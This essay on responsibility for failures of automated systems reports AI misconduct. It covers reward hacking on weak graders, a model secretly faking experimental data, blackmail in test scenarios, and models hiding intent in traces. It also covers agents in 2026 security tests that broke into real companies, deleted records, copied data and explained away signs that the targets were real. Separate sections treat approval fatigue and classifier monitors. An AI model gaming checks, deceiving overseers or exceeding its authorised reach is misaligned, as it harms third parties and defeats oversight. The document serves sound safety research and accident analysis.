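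An OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), compares two copies of a model from the o3-mini family, trained on the same kinds of programming task. One copy had a weak grader that did not detect tampering with the tests, and by the end of training it was trying to cheat about 80 per cent of the time. The other had a stricter grader and almost never tried to cheat. Because the grader was the intended difference between them, this is strong evidence that weak scoring can cause cheating.

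This result also supports the organisational view, since people chose the grader. A critic could argue that all machine misconduct is just a latent condition left by the developer. That may be right about responsibility, but it is less convincing as an account of causes if training gives a model habits that its developers neither chose nor expected.

### Whether cheating spreads to other misconduct

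Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in unrelated areas. If reward hacking has this effect, training on a coding exercise with flawed scoring could make an agent more dangerous in other work.

The OpenAI study found that cheating spread to some other behaviour. The copy that had learned to cheat was more likely to answer confidently when the answer required tools it did not have, and to remove safety oversight in scenarios where doing so helped with its task. But the effect was limited, as both copies scored zero on the study's main test of misalignment.

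Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid reported a much broader effect in 2025. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises their finding that models which learned to reward hack also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety research.

Jose and Stastny then reproduced the effect independently. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has public weights, on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and hints about how to cheat. They ran the training five times for each condition and evaluated the resulting models in three ways. In the first, another AI model held long conversations designed to draw out misconduct. In the second, the model could use blackmail to stop people from introducing a system that would monitor it. In the third, the model acted as a trading assistant and could gain influence by inventing a compliance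 violation and blaming a colleague. Misconduct rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to.

All three tests deliberately gave the model an opportunity for misconduct, and another AI model judged the results. The scores are useful for comparing models with different training, but they do not estimate how often a model would blackmail someone in normal use. The hints also made cheating easier to learn.

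In some runs, the training instructions said that reward hacking was acceptable in this case, a technique researchers call inoculation prompting. These models still learned to cheat, but their misconduct scores were close to those of models that had never learned to. The wider misconduct therefore seems to come less from the trick itself than from the model's association of such tricks with bad behaviour in general.

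Jose and Stastny also tried to supply the same message beforehand, by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Afterwards the model gave favourable answers about reward hacking and defended them when challenged, so the training appeared to have worked. But once the model had learned to cheat, its combined misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents, which was the opposite of what the developers had intended. Of the results in these experiments, this is the best reason for investigating a model's conduct separately from its developers' decisions.

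Other attempts have found less misconduct. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), working at AISI, used publicly available models to repeat Anthropic's work. They found low rates of misconduct except in the test where a model could frame a colleague. They agreed with a reader that the low rates and wide margins of error made it hard to conclude much about inoculation. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports cheating without serious misconduct when reinforcement learning was the only training, and notes that Anthropic had also used synthetic documents. Those documents cannot be the whole explanation, because Jose and Stastny found the effect without them.

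The choice of model may account for some of the disagreement. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained two families of models on one set of exploits and tested them on others. After training, GPT-OSS models used the new exploits more often whether or not anyone asked them to cheat, while Qwen models did so only when explicitly asked. It is fairly well established that poor scoring can teach a model to cheat. Whether the cheating spreads seems to depend on the model and the details of its training, and nobody can yet predict it reliably.

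Evidence of scheming is weaker still, because it comes mostly from invented situations. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe experiments by Lynch and colleagues in which 16 models worked in simulated companies and sometimes chose blackmail or leaked information when threatened with replacement. In a later scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro was overruled about an experiment that it treated in its reasoning trace as removing another model's consent. In 11 of 20 runs, it covertly planted blank data so that the experiment appeared to succeed. This meets the definition of scheming, since the model was secretly working against the task. But the researchers had refined their scenarios against particular models, and in 12 of the 20 runs the model noted in its trace that the situation might be a test. The result shows that such conduct can occur, but the rate of 11 in 20 applies only to that scenario.

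### The "hot mess" objection

So far the argument has assumed that when agents go wrong, they do so in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, question this. Their research, part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, asks how much of a model's error would recur if it attempted the same task again. They divide the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

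Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is the scatter of individual attempts around that average. A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal has high bias, and one that fails differently each time has high variance. The main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, where the model always makes the same mistake, to 1, where all of its error comes from inconsistency.

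Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science, general knowledge and safety questions, and on repairs to real software. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Since harder questions also take longer, they compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more incoherent, although both groups were about equally accurate.

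Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but this trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced variance, as expected from statistical theory, but an agent working on a live system often cannot average over several attempts because its actions are hard to undo.

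The paper concludes that when advanced AI fails at long tasks, the failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, an agent is more like the passive component, and the explanation for an accident would again lie mostly with the people who have to contain unreliable equipment.

Critics objected quickly. RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, argued that the technical meaning of "incoherence" has little to do with the ordinary one, because a model with tiny errors, nearly all of them variance, would count as very incoherent and could still be highly effective. He also pointed out that for Gemma3, another family of models, incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the difference between long and short attempts.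 Short arguments may be able to justify fewer of the possible answers to a question, so the difference would come from the question and not the model. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main observation but argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

One co-author conceded that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for alignment. Another, Sohl-Dickstein, apologised for the hastily written blog post but defended the measure. He expects measured trends to predict the errors of very capable systems better than thought experiments do. He also argued that a deceptive schemer would appear in the data as bias, because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. That is true if it schemes during the measurements, but RobertM was worried about one that behaves well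 until they are over.

Two limits matter more for accidents than the dispute over the word. Hägele and colleagues state the first themselves. They believed the objectives in their tasks were well specified, and they worry that bias would dominate where training rewards the wrong thing. Overreach learned from a weak grader is such a case, so their results are not evidence against it.

The second limit is that the measure captures how much results vary between runs, not how consistently an agent behaves within one. Suppose an agent's code fails a certain test in one run out of ten. With squared error, the total error is 0.1, bias² is 0.01 and variance is 0.09, so error-incoherence is 90 per cent. An agent that crossed a boundary in a tenth of its runs would get the same score and look mostly random, even if it pursued the forbidden route methodically each time. The author who accepted criticism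 of the term acknowledged that they had not studied whether errors within a single run are consistent with one another. In Anthropic's incidents, single agents worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours. Whoever has to stop such an agent is dealing with one run, so it helps little that most other runs would have gone differently.

### Who acted, and why

The dispute over whether errors are consistent or random is about why a machine misbehaves. Lemieux and Abouzeid argue that an investigator can establish a good deal without settling that. They define deviance as breaking a rule held by a specified party, who may be the user who set the task, the developer, or the owner of a system the agent touched. The rule may also be a safety constraint. These rules can conflict, so the investigator has to name whose rule the agent broke. For example, an agent may do exactly what its user asked and still break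 the rules of the company whose server it enters.

They then rate how confident they are that an AI agent performed the action and, separately, that the stated reason for it is correct. The second rating can be high only with a controlled comparison or independent corroboration. Their table groups 18 incidents into 16 entries. The first rating is high in 13 entries and the second in only one, a set of academic experiments on pricing.

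The distinction between what a model did and why it did it is useful in practice because explanations change. Anthropic revised its explanation of its own incidents between July and September 2026, but the finding that its models had acted stayed the same. Reasoning traces cannot settle why a model acted, and training can make them even less reliable. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised models for expressing bad intentions in their traces. The models learned to hide their intentions and continued to misbehave.

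One weakness of the method is that Lemieux and Abouzeid selected incidents in which someone had noticed and disclosed a departure, and they have no comparable cases in which agents met the same gap and left it alone. Showing that an agent broke a rule therefore does not show that its conduct made the difference. Establishing that would take a comparison such as Anthropic's repeated tests, in which one model can be swapped for another.

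They also resist the strongest version of the machine-conduct view. They argue that deviance emerges when people fail to enforce limits and is not inherent to the agent. In their account, the agent is not to blame for deviance and has no duty to prevent it, because it controls none of the conditions that produced its behaviour. Someone else, usually the developer, must therefore take every measure aimed at the model. This is a sensible way to assign duties, and it is compatible with counting the model's conduct as a cause, just as a defective brake can cause a crash without being to blame. If a developer knows that its model crossed a boundary far more often than another model in the same test, it has good reason to retrain or withdraw its model, even if nobody can yet explain the behaviour.

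## Whether operators can be kept attentive in practice

Until developers can show that an agent respects its limits, someone has to watch it. Those who blame operators and those who blame designers disagree mainly about whether anyone can stay attentive while doing so. If reminders, better equipment or a change of routine keep ordinary people attentive, it is fair to expect this of operators. Otherwise, designers cannot rely on it. Laboratory experiments on vigilance suggest that lapses are normal, but the results may not apply to people driving their own cars or looking after their own patients.

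Field studies of drivers, doctors and programmers are closer to real work, but most of them count glances, reminders or missed signals rather than accidents. A remedy can improve those counts without making anyone safer.

### Autopilot before and after the recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating Tesla's Autopilot after a series of crashes into emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. Investigators set aside 377 because the evidence was unclear, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was not fully engaged. In 211 of the others, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 13 of those crashes were fatal.

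For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases and for less than two seconds in only eight. Most of these drivers had more time than the two to four seconds that the NTSB allowed an attentive operator at Tempe. Yet in 82 per cent of the 135 incidents with usable data, the driver did not brake at all or braked less than a second before impact.

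NHTSA used these figures to criticise Autopilot's design rather than the drivers, because the drivers had satisfied Tesla's own attention checks and still crashed. When the agency compared Autopilot with similar systems from other manufacturers, it found that Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to correct the steering and then switched its steering off, whereas the other systems let the driver steer and resumed afterwards. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on drivers with a permissive system.

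The sampled crashes show that Tesla's checks could pass a driver who was not watching the road. A sample of crashes cannot establish how often Autopilot drivers stop watching, or whether they crash more than other drivers, because it leaves out every driver who looked up and braked in time.

Tesla recalled the 2,031,220 affected cars in December 2023, according to NHTSA. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) reports that the company disputed the agency's findings, but Tesla conceded in its filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update that enlarged the warning text on some models, checked drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and became stricter near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway. It also suspended Autopilot for a week after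 three or five strikeouts, depending on whether the car had a usable cabin camera. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, so he would presumably have lost the system several times under this rule. An optional fifth change made it clearer when drivers had cancelled the automatic steering by accident.

Within months, NHTSA doubted that this was enough. Its *Information Request ID RQ24009*, a letter to Tesla dated 6 May 2024, listed 20 crashes of cars that already had the update, nine of them frontal. With the cabin camera covered, the agency's testers found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. They could also turn the optional change on and off while driving. In Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*, Philip Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said Tesla had tried "to do the least possible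 remedy".

The 20 crashes are weak evidence that the update failed. They occurred over just under five months, or about four a month, whereas NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three types in the year to August 2023, or about 18 a month. But the lower rate is not good evidence of an improvement either, because the later count was preliminary and covered only cars with the update, which owners received at different times. A fair comparison needs the number of miles that drivers covered on Autopilot with and without the update, which was requested from Tesla in the letter. By the end of 2025 Tesla had updated nearly 99 per cent of the cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but that figure does not measure whether the update works.

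### What reminders teach drivers

Autopilot's reminders relied on sensing force on the steering wheel. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, studied their effect with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab. Fourteen people who had never used such a system drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. According to GM Authority's *Motorists Multitasking While Using Partial AV Systems, IIHS Study Shows* (2024), they covered 12,000 miles and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles.

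The drivers adapted to the warnings. Quartz reports that between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders rose by 26 per cent, while the rate at which they escalated to stronger warnings fell by 64 per cent. The drivers responded to reminders faster, but once a reminder stopped, they took their hands off the wheel sooner than before. A manufacturer that counted only the stronger warnings would have seen a large improvement.

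About half of the alerts came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor to register. The sensor also could not detect whether the driver was looking at the road. David Harkey, the institute's president, said that drivers will nudge the wheel every few seconds if they learn that this is what paying attention means.

In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, the lead author, Alexandra Mueller, takes a more favourable view of the reminders, calling them "very effective in getting drivers to change their behavior". Replacing long lapses with short ones could prevent crashes, because long lapses are more dangerous. But the institute says that short lapses can become so frequent that the attention between them has little value. The study covered only 14 drivers over one month, so it could not establish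 which effect is larger.

A companion study followed 29 volunteers in a 2017 Volvo S90, according to Green Car Reports. They were distracted for more than 30 per cent of the time they used its partial automation. The trend was less uniform than in the Tesla study. CarExpert's *Study shows how new car safety tech is driving people to distraction* reports that one of the study's three groups did other things about as often in the second fortnight as in the first. Practice does not seem to solve the problem of inattention, though it does not make every driver worse.

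### Eye tracking and the BlueCruise crashes

A camera that tracks the driver's eyes should be much harder to fool with a nudge of the steering wheel. Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways, uses one. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es crashed at night with BlueCruise in hands-free mode, killing three people in other vehicles. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes what the cameras recorded.

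In San Antonio, Texas, the Ford was travelling at about 75 mph when it hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked. Moments earlier, a car ahead had changed lanes to avoid the Honda. During the last five seconds before the crash, the Ford's driver looked at the central screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. In between, he glanced at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds.

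The system classified him as attentive because it warned only after five seconds of continuous looking away, and each glance at the road restarted the count. It did alert him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, but each time he evidently looked up and then went back to the screen. The NTSB calculated that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away from the road.

In the Philadelphia crash, the driver was impaired by alcohol and doing about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The camera recorded her looking towards the windscreen for the last five seconds before the crash, but a still image shows her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone. The system classified his gaze as directed at the windscreen every time. Her impairment makes this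 crash weak evidence about ordinary operators, but the camera fault found in the test could affect any driver.

Steering-wheel sensing is still a poorer method than camera monitoring. In a fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, that the NTSB investigated earlier, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes and had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. A camera measures where the driver is looking, and the NTSB called Ford's approach an improvement over relying on the wheel alone. But neither method can detect a driver who looks at the right place without taking it in, a failure described in Parasuraman and Manzey's model.

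Better rules exist for inattention that a camera can detect. The European New Car Assessment Programme, which rates cars for safety, requires top-rated cars to warn a driver who has looked away for a total of ten seconds within a thirty-second period. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds, and the system must also detect a phone held in the position used in Philadelphia. Under these rules, the San Antonio driver might well have received another warning. It is less certain that the warning would have helped, since he had ignored the purpose of the last one within eight seconds.

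KTVZ reports that Ford's spokesperson told CNN the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That is accurate but does not answer the criticism that the equipment, working as Ford had designed it, let drivers stop watching. As at Tempe, the NTSB named the driver's failure as the probable cause of each crash, but it traced both failures partly to overreliance on the automation and told Ford to change the product. Shepardson reports for Reuters that the board's chair said the crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated version.

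### Doctors who work with AI

Doctors' long training and responsibility for patients should make them hard to lull into inattention. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 breast X-rays looked. Each image came with a rating supposedly from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

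| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggested rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The study measures how easily a suggestion can mislead radiologists. It does not measure how many cancers they miss in practice, because no patient depended on the answers and the suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, an error rate that would make a real product of little use.

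*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors perform without an aid after getting used to it. The study followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The endoscopists continued to do some examinations without it. In examinations without the software, they found at least one adenoma, a growth in the bowel that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the software was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after.

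This drop is worrying because the doctors were working on real patients. However, the study compared two periods and had no group of endoscopists who never received the software, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some or all of the drop. In the later period, the endoscopists found adenomas in only about 25 per cent of patients even with the software, a lower rate than before it was introduced. Trials usually find that such software raises detection, so something besides lost skill had probably changed. If the effect is real, three months seems a short time for experts to lose a skill, and they may instead have begun to look less carefully.

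### What an approval rate proves

Programmers who use coding agents supervise them more explicitly. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent and says that such a high rate suggests many users approve prompts by reflex.

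A high approval rate alone does not show that reviewers are inattentive. If 2 actions in 1,000 are harmful, as in the invented reviewer example, a perfect reviewer approves 99.8 per cent of them. A person who approves 97 per cent could be reading every command and sometimes objecting to a harmless one. The rise from 93 to 97 per cent does not show that attention is falling either, because the two figures may come from different users and tasks.

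The important measure is how often people approve dangerous actions, which can only be found by testing. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, which gave them coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the test was about approvals. Only 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. Anthropic's classifier, a separate AI model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

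The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped six of those. Adding a person to the classifier raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to only 89.6 per cent. If people and software had failed independently, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116. The testers seem to have overlooked some of the same commands as the software, which makes them a weaker second layer of defence than their overall catch rate suggests.

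The result has limits. The testers were working on someone else's invented project, where a mistake would have no consequences for them, and a programmer protecting a live database might look harder. Anthropic also published the figures to justify making its classifier the default, in what it calls auto mode. But with a catch rate of 13.6 per cent, manual approval would have to improve a lot to become a reliable control.

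Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users more often let the agent run without approving each step. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of the figures, new users did this in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 or more sessions in over 40 per cent. Anthropic cautions that some of the rise may just reflect people changing a default setting to suit them. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, about 9 per cent of the time compared with 5 per cent for newer users.

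Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* says that users who no longer approve each step interrupt when something seems unusual. This may mean that they have moved from checking every step to watching for trouble. But interrupting is now their only way to object, so we would expect more interruptions even if their attention had stayed the same or fallen. The figures also cannot show how many dangerous steps went by without an interruption.

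By Anthropic's count, 62 per cent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Without an automatic check, these users would realistically have gone without any check rather than read each prompt carefully.

### Remedies and what they change

Nearly all of the proposed remedies have some evidence that they affect attention or detection. Far fewer have evidence on accidents.

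| Remedy | Effect on attention or detection | Effect on accidents or harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders to inattentive drivers | Drivers respond sooner but lapse more often | No evidence in these studies |
| Fewer, better-chosen checks | Radiologists found more cancers with fewer readings | No evidence for AI agents |
| Planted test errors | Reveal how much people miss | No evidence in these studies |
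| Rotation | Helps in the laboratory | No evidence in these studies |
| Forced engagement through shared steering | Drivers are more likely to stay alert | No evidence in these studies |
| Warnings of an imminent collision | Direct the driver to the hazard | About 27% fewer rear-end crashes |
| Automatic braking with such warnings | Works without attention | About 50% fewer rear-end crashes |
| Automatic blocking of an agent's commands | Works without attention | Less serious harm, but users chose which mode to use |

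Operators may pay closer attention if they are prompted less often. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans they were asked to approve, but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. This suggests that people think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones, although they may have rejected some plans for being clumsy rather than dangerous. Anthropic's earlier tests of its classifier give a better idea of the possible gain. The classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions and caught 83 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Applied to 1,000 actions of which 2 are harmful, these rates would produce between five and six flags, few enough for a person to read with care, and nearly 30 per cent of them would be right. The calculation combines two different sets of data, though, and Anthropic's product mostly blocks flagged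 actions instead of asking about them.

In a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women, reported by Lång and colleagues in 2023, software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read most of the images, and two read those with the highest scores. This approach found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under the usual practice of having two radiologists read every mammogram, and required 44 per cent fewer readings. The radiologists could also see the software's marks, so better use of their attention may not explain the whole gain. Still, the trial shows that people prone to automation bias can do better with a machine than without one when the work is well organised.

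Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When some of them later read the same images in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed only 12 per cent. Rarity alone therefore makes professionals miss more, even in real clinical work. Planting occasional errors in reviewers' work is an excellent way to measure this effect, and an employer that relies on human approval has little excuse for not doing it. It is less promising as a cure, because making dangers seem common would take many planted errors, and each one uses some of the reviewer's time.

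In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Rotating reviewers through shorter shifts might prevent some of this decline, although the testers who got through many prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even if rotation removed the decline completely, reviewers would still refuse only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands, so fatigue accounts for only a small part of what they missed.

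Employers and manufacturers can require some action that keeps the operator involved. Nudging a steering wheel takes as little attention as the log-keeping that Bainbridge criticised, so the action has to be part of the task. An IIHS survey described by The Verge Today (2024) found that drivers were more likely to stay alert if they could adjust the steering without switching the automation off. The NTSB cites research suggesting that drivers also rely less on a car that keeps to the middle of its lane less precisely, because they notice its limits. This approach makes the product less polished, and its benefit does not extend to hands-free systems.

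**Hazard warnings and automatic stops.** The best accident data concern equipment that reacts to the hazard rather than to the driver's inattention. Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS (2017) compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without forward collision warning and automatic braking. Cars with warnings alone had 27 per cent fewer rear-end crashes, and cars with both systems had 50 per cent fewer. Operators can therefore still respond usefully to an alarm that sounds rarely and for a good reason. These results come mostly from people who were steering themselves, and drivers who have handed the steering to the car may respond less well.

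Automatic braking can also miss the same hazards as the driver. Neither Ford braked in the 2024 crashes. Ford told investigators that, at night and at high speed, its sensors would probably not detect a stationary car with enough confidence for the system to act. The company had also designed the cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, to avoid braking for bridges and signs. The same conditions therefore kept both the cruise control and its backup, automatic braking, from responding, which left only the driver to brake. A lower speed would have helped even if the driver was inattentive. The NTSB found that at 45 mph the warning and braking systems in the Philadelphia car would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or reduce the impact. It recommended that Ford keep automatic braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and limit how far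 drivers can exceed the speed limit.

For coding agents, the closest equivalent to crash data comes from sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. Of these, 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Another AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so if they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, the comparison makes auto mode look safer than it is.

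Anthropic's automatic check still leaves some decisions to the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval, so the user gets the cases that the software could not resolve. This is Bainbridge's irony again, though the user can at least see from the repeated blocks that something is wrong. Anthropic also advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and conceded in its earlier post that replacing careful review with the classifier is "arguably a regression". Operators can fairly be expected to review a few important changes, given warning and enough time, but not, on the evidence of these tests, to watch for one bad command among hundreds of good ones.

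## Whether Anthropic's 2026 test incidents were lapses or misbehaviour

When Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests in 2026, they worked for hours without needing anyone's approval. Nobody had the chance to refuse a command, as a programmer does even when approving an agent's commands by reflex. The incidents are an unusually clear case for comparing human lapses with machine misbehaviour because Anthropic changed its own explanation. In July it mainly blamed the set-up of the tests, but six weeks later it concluded that the models had also behaved badly.

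### The exercises and the open connection

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information called the flag. Anthropic runs them before releasing a model to learn how good it is at hacking. For that reason, the models had their usual safety training but not the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's public products.

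Irregular, a security company, built the exercises. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts described the exercises as simulations without internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew. The prompts also did not limit which systems the model could search for the flag.

Nobody had properly checked the models' internet connections before the tests began, and no live monitoring stopped the runs. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the event. It had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Once that configuration failed, only a model's own conduct could keep it out of other people's systems.

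Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test. It began on 23 July, searched 141,006 runs and had identified three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. The search missed a fourth incident, from January, because Anthropic had overlooked a set of runs that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found that incident in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

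Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the flag on its assigned target. In four runs, it came across a real company with a nearly identical name and attacked that instead. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library of Python packages for the fictional company to install. An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule, and broke into an unrelated company's system while looking for the flag elsewhere. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 disabled its own target by accident. It issued the command to give up eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped the command from working. It then entered a third party's machine.

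Anthropic's two main accounts of the harm differ:

| Model | Account of 30 July | What the September account adds or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | It also altered user records, deleted a user's account and copied chat histories |
| Mythos 5 | Its package ran on 15 systems; it used one security firm's credentials to reach more of that firm's infrastructure | The infrastructure included a live database; all 15 systems probably belonged to security firms checking new packages |
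| Internal research model | Compromised one company's application | It also copied files and left a script for remote control |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Not yet found | It gained administrator access, changed settings and read one person's details |

Opus 4.7 read and copied data in the July account, while the research model in the September account also destroyed some. The company affected in September would therefore have to repair its records as well as change its passwords. Anthropic also had to correct the September account, having first written that the model had penetrated several neighbouring systems and changed this to one a day later.

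### The July explanation

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model through a test). It reasoned that the prompt had told the models they were offline, so it was arguably reasonable for them to take real systems for part of the exercise, especially as such exercises often include realistic details. Their task was to attack a target, and none of them had to break out of anything, whereas OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to escape. Anthropic also saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The most recent of the three models stopped once it realised that its target was real, which gave the company cautious hope that newer models behave better.

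This argument has merit. If a company hires a security tester to attack a mock network and wrongly tells them it is sealed, most people would blame the company when the tester hits a real machine. But the excuse holds only if the tester's belief is honest and reasonable, and the July account already contained evidence against that.

Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning trace that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was fake, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. It spent most of the run trying to get past the library's registration checks, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. Anthropic conceded that a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer an exercise. Mistaking the real internet for a fake one does not explain Opus 4.7's behaviour, because it recognised that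 the company was real and carried on.

### What Anthropic withdrew in September

By the end of August Anthropic had partly changed its position, describing the incidents as a failure of operational security combined with two problems in the models. Its full assessment in September named these as biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify continuing, and recklessness, which means persisting with a task even when this could cause harm. Lemieux and Abouzeid sensibly treat both terms as names for patterns rather than traits, because naming a pattern does not explain it.

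Anthropic also withdrew its claims about what the models had believed. It had based those claims on the traces, in which Mythos 5 and the research model kept calling the internet a simulation, and it now said it should not have relied on the models' own statements. Traces are generally poor evidence of motive, and in this case the company also had specific reasons to doubt them.

It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the responses the original model had received from outside systems, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 per cent of the responses to be signs of a real system. The original model had clearly judged only three of them that way, about 1 per cent. It had described 72 per cent as part of the simulation and had not raised the question for the rest.

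Part of this gap may have innocent causes. The copies had not seen the prompt's statement that the model was offline, and a model that trusted that statement would have good reason to discount signs of a real network. Anthropic also asked the copies a direct question, while the original model commented only in passing.

However, neither point explains how the model's answers changed during the run. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88 per cent of answers. About 180 actions later, it did so in roughly 15 per cent. The false statement was in the prompt throughout, while signs that the internet was real had been accumulating.

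The model also admitted possible harm more often when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read (27 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent otherwise). When it admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7 per cent. These answers contradict one another, so they cannot all be accurate reports of a single belief.

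Anthropic looked for further evidence in the model's internal activity, using tools that turn it into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where the trace described the environment as simulated, the tools' output gave some indication that it was real. The tools can produce false output, and Anthropic treats this result as inconclusive.

### Changing the record and running the models again

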